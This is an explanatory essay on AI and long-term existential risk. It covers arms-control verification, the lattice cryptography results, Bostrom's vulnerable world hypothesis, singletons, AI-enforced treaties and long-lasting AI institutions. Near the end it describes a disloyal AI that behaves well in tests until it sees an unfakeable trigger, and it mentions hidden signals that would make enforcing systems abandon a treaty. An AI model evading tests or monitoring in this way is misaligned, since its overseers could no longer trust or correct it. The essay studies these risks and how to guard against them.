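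AI could make arms control easier to verify. Two countries sometimes reject a treaty that would suit them both because each fears the other will cheat and that inspectors will steal secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. Such a system might examine a warhead inside a sealed room, report only whether the warhead complied with the treaty, and erase everything else. AI could also search possible agreements for one that every party prefers to an arms race.

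Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which means solving alignment and security well enough to convince an enemy. They would also have to want an agreement. Ord raised his assessment of nuclear risk because Russia had invaded Ukraine and because New START, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, was due to expire in February 2026 with no possibility of renewal. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. AI could also increase nuclear risk by helping one country find another's submarines, since the second country might fear losing its deterrent and become more willing to strike first.

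### Technologies not yet invented

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that future technologies plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of human extinction. They are also the hardest to prepare for. AI systems might warn of a dangerous invention before anyone makes it, and might then develop a defence first.

AI would also speed up dangerous inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technology in less than ten years, possibly including new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. If the danger comes from each invention rather than each passing year, faster research packs the same danger into less time. People would also have less time to respond. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Politicians would still think at human speed, though good AI advisers could make up for some of the lost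 time.

No one could be sure the defences were complete, either. Bernard lists the absence of "unknown unknowns" as a separate premise of the optimistic view, because an AI might deal with every threat that it or humans had thought of and still miss another.

### Shulman's reasons for expecting risk to approach zero

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, is much more optimistic. In a September 2022 comment, reproduced on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, he argued that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. His seven reasons depend on AI to different degrees.

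| Shulman's reason | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Helpful |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation are everywhere and stop biological threats | Helpful |
| Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Helpful |
| Cheap local production lets small supply chains regrow after a disaster | Helpful, especially with capable robots |
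| Space settlement limits the reach of any local disaster | Helpful |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI and many other threats | Essential |
| Technology makes policies stable, as when AI police enforce weapons treaties for billions of years | Essential to his example |

Someone who doubts that AGI is coming could still accept most of this list, since ordinary economic growth might eventually pay for sterile air and secure food supplies. AI's contribution would be to bring these protections sooner. At Ord's background risk of about 9% per century, waiting three centuries for them would carry a 24% chance of catastrophe, while getting them in 30 years would carry about 3%, if faster progress did not itself raise the risk.

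Shulman thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state, and he put the risk per century after that at around 1 in a million, which would give about a 99% chance of lasting a further million years. His comment lists mechanisms without estimating their costs. The "ubiquitous" measures he describes against biological threats would take a great deal of construction, and only his last two reasons would help much against unforeseen dangers.

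### Building the protective tools early

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus on the order in which AI's abilities arrive. They group the useful applications by purpose. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people understand what is happening. Some, like the treaty inspectors, would help groups cooperate. Others would work on a particular danger directly, for example by automating alignment research or watching for new pathogens.

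They concede that market demand will produce most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But a few months could matter. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus appears in March, and AI that can screen DNA orders for such designs appears in September. Bringing the screening forward by seven months would put it in place before the threat appears. This is Yudkowsky's ordering argument on a much smaller scale, applied to particular AI tools instead of whole technologies.

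People can speed up a tool's development by collecting training data, devising tests of its performance, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for it. They can also prepare the institutions that would use it. A single group can do much of this alone, so it is what Yudkowsky calls a local strategy, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require a wide consensus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be working to speed up such tools in 2025.

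Some of these tools could do serious harm. A small group might use better coordination to take power and keep it. Someone could use a tool for making unbreakable commitments to extort others, or the tool could bind humanity to a choice before people are wise enough to choose well.

### Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

If attack usually takes less sophistication than defence, as Yudkowsky argued, each advance in AI would help attackers first.

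Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about an apocalypse and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, but failed because it lacked the skill. Ord worries that language models will teach such groups what they need to know.

Clean air and sequencing are almost purely defensive, work against many pathogens and require little effort from the public. But defenders already know about them and mainly lack the money and political will to install them. An AI that supplies only knowledge would therefore help attackers more in the short run. One that also made construction and manufacturing very cheap could help defenders more.

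Defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity, because they can search their own software for flaws before attackers see it, then copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the attacks did not affect systems in use. HAWK was still a candidate, so the weakness could be addressed before the system came into use.

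Anthropic limited access to Mythos to vetted organisations, which gives defenders a short head start, since open-weight models are only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. Faulty implementations of encryption are also easier to attack than the mathematics behind it. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* points out that attackers usually target these implementations, and they exist in every old device that nobody updates.

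### The lattice cryptography results

In November 2026, AI produced results for both attack and defence in the same field. A failure of encryption would probably not be an existential catastrophe, but it could expose the systems that run banks, power grids and armed forces.

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects the internet, so governments are moving to replacements. Two of the new US standards are ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make the calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

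On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on some of the problems behind the two standards. The attack is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster for large enough keys, but those keys would be far larger than any in use. At practical sizes it is much slower. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who had reviewed the paper, the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Such a computer could not be built because the observable universe does not contain enough atoms.

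According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra patterns and are slower to use. Cryptographers can gain confidence in a system by proving that anyone who broke it could also solve another problem that has resisted every attack, or by measuring more precisely how effective known attacks are.

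The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but it expects others to improve the attack soon. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the standards' resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if engineers scaled them up in a certain way. Using larger keys to strengthen a weakened system might therefore add less security than expected. The panel advised organisations to continue the move to the new standards, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it remained confident in its standards.

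A single practical attack on one system would matter more than any number of good results about another, so three reassuring papers and one attack do not show that defenders have the advantage. Defenders benefited in this case because they learned of a possible weakness long before anyone could exploit it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. That holds if the people who find a weakness report it. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing, but a criminal group or a hostile state would not have.

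The episode may also be mild. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the lattice work was separate from unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). US officials urged a faster switch to the new standards because of those discoveries, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

### What people will pay for and deploy

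Installation is the slow part of this defence. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to move most of the rest. It takes this long partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption, which organisations have to update separately. An adversary can also steal encrypted data now and decrypt it once the tools exist, and no later upgrade will protect that data. AI could write much of the new code, but somebody still has to find the old devices, test the replacements and pay for them.

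Pandemic defence has weaker support than encryption, which has deadlines and customers who want it, because a company that cleans its air pays the whole bill while much of the benefit goes to people outside the building. Ord found government spending on biodefence after Covid disappointing from the start in Britain and even worse in the United States, though many people in biosecurity had expected governments to overspend at first and then lose interest.

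Advanced AI could make the world much richer, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued in 2020 that a richer world can afford to devote more of its resources to safety. Installing filters would take far less political will than it does today if they cost almost nothing and robots did the work. But the dangerous abilities may arrive while protection is still expensive, and its value would then depend on whether governments buy it in time. Suppose AI could design defences that would prevent nine in ten of the pandemics behind Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Fully deployed, they would reduce the risk to 1 in 300. With only an even chance that governments would install them in time, the risk would be about 1 in 55.

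## Would lasting safety need a single world authority?

Filters, vaccines and software repairs protect people only from attacks that have a workable defence. Some future weapon may be as hard to stop as a nuclear explosion and much easier to make. Safety would then depend on preventing anyone from using it. A country can prevent many attacks inside its own borders, but a pandemic that starts in one country can spread to all the others.

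### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one mainly by luck.

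He illustrates this with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but in the alternative history, anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. If the US government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery anyway.

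According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
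- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Civilisation might recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

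A technology could make the world vulnerable in four ways.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": nuclear submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so each side wants to attack before the other does |
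| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | People go ahead with a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

The last kind of accident has a partial precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But scientists later predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Humanity was fortunate that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield rather than the one about the atmosphere.

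### Policing individuals and governing states

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds them inadequate. Stopping all invention would do so much harm that he counts it as an existential catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help only a little, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number required could fall anywhere in a range spanning five powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 6% of that range. Bostrom guesses that this halving would remove 5% or 10% of the risk from easily made weapons.

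That leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. AI makes that price conceivable, since paying people to watch everyone would cost far more.

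The other remedy is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when they have powerful reasons to break it. Better policing cannot do this, because states control the police. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world would need both remedies, because any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. To use invented numbers, if each of 195 countries had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping every such attempt for a century, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 82%.

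Governments might also have to build this machinery before anyone has seen a black ball. The superpowers spent decades negotiating over nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament, although both accepted the danger was real. But a blog post explaining how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom suggests that states could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could reduce the danger by making the system work only when several independent bodies approve. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

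*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises surveillance and global governance as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter replies that Bostrom claims much less than this suggests, since he says the case for these measures is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. The case for making everyone wear a camera also depends on how often less drastic defences would work. It is much weaker if most black balls turn out to be pathogens that clean air and early detection can stop.

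### What a singleton could do

A singleton would be the strongest form of global governance. Arms races happen because each state fears that its rivals will get ahead, and a singleton has no rivals. It could order every state to dismantle a weapon, then keep inspecting them to make sure nobody rebuilt it. It could also prevent future conflicts, such as a race between space colonists that uses up resources they might have shared. The LessWrong post *Singleton* argues that a world government would help against most large existential risks, with the important exception of a stable tyranny.

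A singleton would not have to run everyday life. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent one that people would hardly notice. It would guarantee their security and leave the rest to them. His argument from black balls supports little more than the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. He notes that, in theory, either a single dominant superpower or a world state could provide this.

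In 2005 Bostrom thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. The political theorist Alexander Wendt went further and called a world state inevitable. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, hardly any scholars in the debate want a coercive, centralised world government, and most now discuss a looser "global governance" that includes civil society.

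AI makes a singleton more feasible than it has ever been. A world government staffed by people would need millions of soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could do the monitoring cheaply, and if its makers had solved alignment, they could build enforcers that reliably follow a set of rules. In 2005 Bostrom thought encryption might make a centralised singleton harder to form. By 2019 he had described how cameras that can see everyone's keyboard and screen could get around encryption without breaking it.

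### Treaties that AI systems enforce

States could also use AI to keep promises to one another without forming a world government. Ordinary treaties have often failed because nobody could check whether states were complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a sophisticated weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators began working on a verification system in 1991, but the United States withdrew its support ten years later, arguing that the system would not detect cheating and would expose military and business secrets. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba describe this history in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They add that biology is harder to inspect than nuclear technology because making a pathogen has no bottleneck comparable to enriching uranium.

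MacAskill's Forethought essay on lasting effects proposes that two countries could make a binding treaty by having AI enforce it in both. Suppose they want to ban weapons that can find and destroy each other's nuclear submarines. A treaty along the lines he sketches might work like this:

1. The two governments write the rules, including how to settle disputes and whether the treaty ever expires.
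2. They jointly train an AI system that understands the rules and has enforcing them as its goal. Engineers from both countries examine the training data, the code and the finished system.
3. Each country builds its military and police AI systems to obey the treaty. An admiral who orders them to track the other side's submarines gets a refusal.
4. Each country inspects the other's systems and confirms that the versions in use are the ones it examined.
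5. The enforcing systems look for secret attempts to build forces that do not obey the treaty, and stop them.
6. When the rules are unclear, the enforcing systems consult the jointly trained AI. Both countries keep copies of it, so neither can alter it unnoticed.

Each side may prefer this to an arms race, because war and economic conflict waste resources that they could otherwise divide. A government that later changed its mind could not simply order its forces to cheat.

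The treaty depends on the countries being able to verify what every enforcing system will do, including in untested situations. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. Without such verification, one country could hide an instruction that makes its robots abandon the treaty when they receive a secret signal. The countries would also have to find every force that matters, because even perfect knowledge of the declared systems would not rule out an undeclared factory. And if both countries relied on the same flawed AI, it could fail in both at once.

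A treaty between two countries would not bind a third. If all the major powers joined and none could ever leave, the arrangement would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a term he defines broadly enough to include even a self-enforcing moral code. Its members might still govern themselves in nearly every other respect, but a permanent treaty can lock in a mistake as easily as a world government can.

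### Caplan's totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan considers world government a danger comparable to those it is meant to prevent. He recalled on Econlib (2008) that in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

Caplan's argument begins with how briefly the worst regimes lasted. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich survived less than thirteen years. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. In extracts from a draft of the chapter, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether these ones failed by accident.

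Caplan thinks the weak point of totalitarian states is succession. Such a state lasts only if each new leader believes in the system as firmly as the last. While free countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep those ideas out without falling behind. Caplan therefore names two main dangers: technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and political movement towards world government. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for such a government.

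Bostrom accepts much of this and writes that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. When a single country adopts ruinous policies, other countries may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes the same point about emigration, which lets people "vote with their feet" when elections do not help. It also argues that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

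Herb Kahler, a commenter on Caplan's 2005 post, suggested that world government might make tyranny less likely because would-be dictators often justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. But a government set up to guard against black balls could point to them instead, as a permanent threat.

The EA Forum overview *Stable totalitarianism* considers Caplan's outcome fairly unlikely because it takes several difficult steps. A regime would have to gain control of a large part of the world and then entrench itself. But if humanity had already formed a world government for safety, whoever captured it would have completed the first step. Bostrom's proposal should therefore be judged by the chance of lasting tyranny given a world authority, which is higher than Caplan's overall 5%. If there is a one in four chance that such an authority will form,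 and nearly all of the risk comes from cases where it does, the chance given an authority is about 20%.

Whether that is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the alternative is. A background risk of 9% per century, as Ord's estimates imply, would give a 61% chance of catastrophe over ten centuries if it never fell. An authority that removed all of that risk but carried a 20% risk of permanent tyranny would be worth accepting. If the background risk were 1% per century, the ten-century chance would be about 10%, and the authority would be the greater danger. Caplan seems to hold something like the second view. After reading the whole collection, he wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause and that he had never lost sleep even over his own chapter.

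### Would a world without rivals decay?

A world authority might also fail without becoming cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson asks whether global governance is more like a competitive industry, which keeps innovating, or like firms, empires and legal systems, which tend to decay. If global governance is more like the second group, a world government could become worse at protecting people and have no competitor to replace it.

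In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that world governments as we know how to run them would probably not last long. He worries more about a world run by "futarchy", his proposal for choosing policies by betting markets that predict which ones will achieve an agreed goal. If the goal were to preserve the government for as long as possible while keeping residents content, such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as the culture declined comfortably towards extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance* supports this worry by arguing that weak government may be a large part of why societies have had to compete, and that competition weeds out customs that harm the societies that keep them.

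Bostrom's partial answer is that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies, and that one run by a superintelligence need not be as rigid or unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. Hanson's evidence comes from institutions run by people, so it may not apply to AI. But societies that exist by the singleton's permission cannot overthrow it if its goals are the problem. Even if they show that a better way of life is possible, the singleton decides whether to learn from them.

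Decay would also undo the safety that justified the authority. If the authority collapsed after three centuries, people would still know how to make every weapon it had suppressed, and they might have let their other defences lapse.

### A balance of power

Many independent states could perhaps live safely side by side if none could conquer another. This might be possible under defence-dominance, a condition in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders for a time, until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the defenders' advantage permanent. The distances between stars, for example, could let whoever settled a star system first keep it indefinitely.

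Such a world would preserve the competition that Hanson values and the places of refuge that Caplan wants, as long as people could move between states. But conquest would no longer remove governments that treated their people terribly, and the first division of resources could last as long as civilisation does.

A balance of power can also protect people only if it exists, and MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because a small lead grows quickly when abilities grow ever faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. To help prevent this dominance, they also suggest spreading data centres and the supply of essential chip components across several democracies.

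Even a perfect balance fails if one actor can destroy everyone without conquering anyone. Strong borders would not stop an engineered pathogen or an experiment that destroyed the planet. Wide separation in space would protect against the pathogen, but not against a weapon that could cross interstellar distances.

### Favouring defensive technology

Another way to avoid a central authority is to influence which technologies arrive first, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose for AI tools. The general strategy, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make nuclear bombs easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

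Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He wants developers to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge, such as indoor air filters, secure software and better tools for judging information. Unlike the Panopticon, an air filter protects people without sending information about them to anyone, so a tyrant who seized power would gain little from it.

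This approach works as long as a defence exists and people can tell in advance which technologies will need one. Bostrom points out that the colour of each ball in his original urn is a complete surprise. In reality researchers often have clues, but they can miss a danger, as they did with the lithium in Castle Bravo. The approach cannot give lasting safety if protection remains much harder than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage even at technological maturity, when nearly every important technology that is possible has been developed.

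A few careful choices would also not be enough once many people could destroy everyone. If a thousand groups had the means, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of trying, the chance of catastrophe with no defence would be about 1% per year, or 63% over a century. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce it to about 1% per century, but humanity would still almost certainly not survive a million years unless the risk kept falling.

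Partial controls could reduce the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own the machines. This takes far less central power than monitoring everyone, but it works only while the dangerous step depends on equipment rare enough to control.

If a single person could destroy the world within seconds using ordinary materials, even a world authority might not react in time. It would have to control what people know or think so that nobody learns the method or wants to use it. Enforcers powerful enough to stop every rival could also destroy everyone, and nobody outside the authority would be left to restrain them.

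## Could an AI-based institution last for millions of years?

A world authority or an AI-enforced treaty protects people only while it keeps working. By the same survival formula, an institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of collapsing or abandoning its purpose averages about 1 in 14,000 per century, and no government has been nearly that stable.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to last for millions of years. They reason that people could preserve a detailed statement of almost any goal without losing information, AI systems could carry it out faithfully, and an institution that already dominated the world could prevent any disruption. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. They do not claim that this would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, since engineers might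 need more time to make AI stable as well as capable.

### Why past regimes fell

Foreign powers ended many earlier regimes. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also force change without conquest. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders. No world government has ever existed, but this is weak evidence about whether one could form now, because until recently it wasn't technically possible.

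Leaders also grow old and die, which creates the problem of succession that Caplan describes, and in a democracy each new generation brings new views. AI systems would not age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places to protect them from accidents and assassins. But ageing may matter less than Caplan thinks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

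New technology changes which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity. Even before then, a coalition that controlled nearly everything would be unlikely to lose control to opponents whose values a new invention favoured. But an invention could still force an institution to give up one of its aims. For example, an institution might aim to stay in power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone. If a new form of media then led the citizens to want a different institution, the existing one could no longer do all three.

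Rebels succeed either because the army and police help them or stand aside, or because they can defeat the forces that stay loyal. Aligned AI soldiers and officials would neither help rebels nor stand aside, and rebels could not defeat an institution with an overwhelming advantage in power.

Most of these answers assume that the institution already dominates the world. They explain how it could keep its power, but not how it would gain that power.

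### Preserving the goal

Laws and scriptures record only a little of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering, and the text is not detailed enough to show what they would have said.

An institution could instead preserve a mind. It might scan a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, and consult the digital copy centuries later. Or it could train an AI to predict the founders' views on new questions by having it discuss difficult cases with them at length and keep extensive records. The institution's goal might be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or honour a particular religion.

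A mind on a computer is a very long string of bits, and hardware occasionally corrupts them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit, compare them regularly, and reset any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between repairs, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two have flipped, which has a probability of

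3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. With 9 copies the majority is wrong about once in 80 million repairs, and with 25 copies about 5 times in 10²⁰.

Even tiny chances add up over a million years. The last column below is for a mind of 10¹⁵ bits (about 125 terabytes) that is repaired daily.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that one vote on one bit fails | State of the mind after a million years |
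|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Random noise |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | Random noise |
| 25 | 5 in 10²⁰ | About 17,000 wrong bits |
| 49 | 5 in 10³⁷ | Less than a 1 in 5 trillion chance of even one wrong bit |

Roughly doubling the number of copies from 25 to 49 reduces the errors in the record from thousands to almost certainly none, because the error rate falls exponentially as copies increase. Better error-correcting codes could achieve this with much less storage.

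Computers can also calculate reliably in this way. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes into the next step. The number of machines needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a million trillion steps needs only about one and a half times as many machines as one with a trillion.

All of this depends on errors being independent. If some event had a 1 in a million chance each day of corrupting every copy at once, the institution would lose its record after about 2,700 years on average, whether it kept 9 copies or 9,000. Spreading the copies across the Earth, and later across space, protects against meteors and earthquakes, but much less against a weakness they all share, such as a security hole in the software that runs them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant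 institution, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world that it could not do in a decentralised one.

### Getting AI systems to carry it out

An institution also needs AI systems that pursue its goal. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem. It would only need to align human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competitors from using unaligned AI. The AI's values would also only need to be close to the founders'. For example, a system that enforces a weapons ban could misjudge borderline cases, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

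Stability depends most on the AI's failures being unintentional. An institution with spare copies of everything can recover from nearly all accidents, but a saboteur would look for a failure that the institution could not recover from. A few accidents, such as a physics experiment that destroys everything, could also be impossible to recover from, so the institution would have to be exceptionally careful to avoid them.

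The institution could look for saboteurs by watching how its AI systems behave in simulated crises. Testers as capable as the system being tested could usually spot any flaw that would reveal the simulation. But some situations are easy to recognise and practically impossible to fake. For example, nobody can feasibly find the prime factors of certain very large numbers, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until someone showed it those factors, and no simulation would catch it. The institution would then have to supervise its AI systems whenever something unprecedented appeared, or examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

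### How a perfectly preserved goal can still change

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it does not prevent a correctly running program from reaching different conclusions later.

People's values change when they are hungry, as they age, under social pressure, and when they hear new arguments. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals might be able to build an AI without most of these tendencies. But an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. If its goals were stored in a separate file, learning would not change them, and the institution would only have to protect the file. In humans, though, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI is similar, anything it learns might shift its values slightly.

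The concepts in a goal can also change, even if the institution stores the goal's wording without error. Suppose the founders told the institution to keep decisions democratic, with one vote per person, and centuries later people learn to copy their minds. If every copy has a vote, anyone who can afford a billion copies can win an election, but denying copies the vote excludes beings who think and feel just as voters do. The original instruction does not settle whether copies should vote, and either answer changes what "democratic" will mean in later decisions.

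### Resets, votes and limits on inquiry

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways to keep an institution's goals stable even if individual AI systems sometimes drift.

For a hard question, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, brief it and ask for its judgement. The copy would have had no time to drift. Whoever briefed it could influence its judgement, so the institution might brief several copies in different ways, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. The briefings would get longer as the world changed. After a million years, a fresh copy might need years of education to understand a dispute, and its values could change as it learned.

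AI systems that do routine work could return to a well-tested state after each task. A system that has to think about a research problem for years could not do this, so copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject would approve or reject each of its new ideas. The copies might not follow every detail, but they could block anything catastrophic.

The institution could also put decisions to a vote among many AI systems with slightly different experiences. Voting protects against random drift for the same reason it protects against random hardware errors. If 25 systems each have an independent 1% chance of adopting some strange interpretation, the majority will almost never adopt it. But if a new argument persuades all 25, they will adopt its conclusion unanimously, and the institution can't tell from the vote whether that conclusion is a subtle mistake or moral progress.

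The most drastic remedy is to keep AI systems away from anything that might change their values. An institution could end philosophical inquiry and, if that was not enough, halt technological and social change. A society where nothing new happens would rarely have to reinterpret its rules. But it would be unlikely to discover its founders' mistakes, and it might still be on Earth when changes in the sun kill all complex life, 1 to 2 billion years from now.

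Inquiry could also limit how many kinds of goals an institution can preserve. If careful thinkers all eventually reach the same moral conclusions, as they might if there are objective moral truths, then institutions that keep inquiring will end up behaving alike, whatever values they started with. Only institutions that refuse to inquire could preserve arbitrary values.

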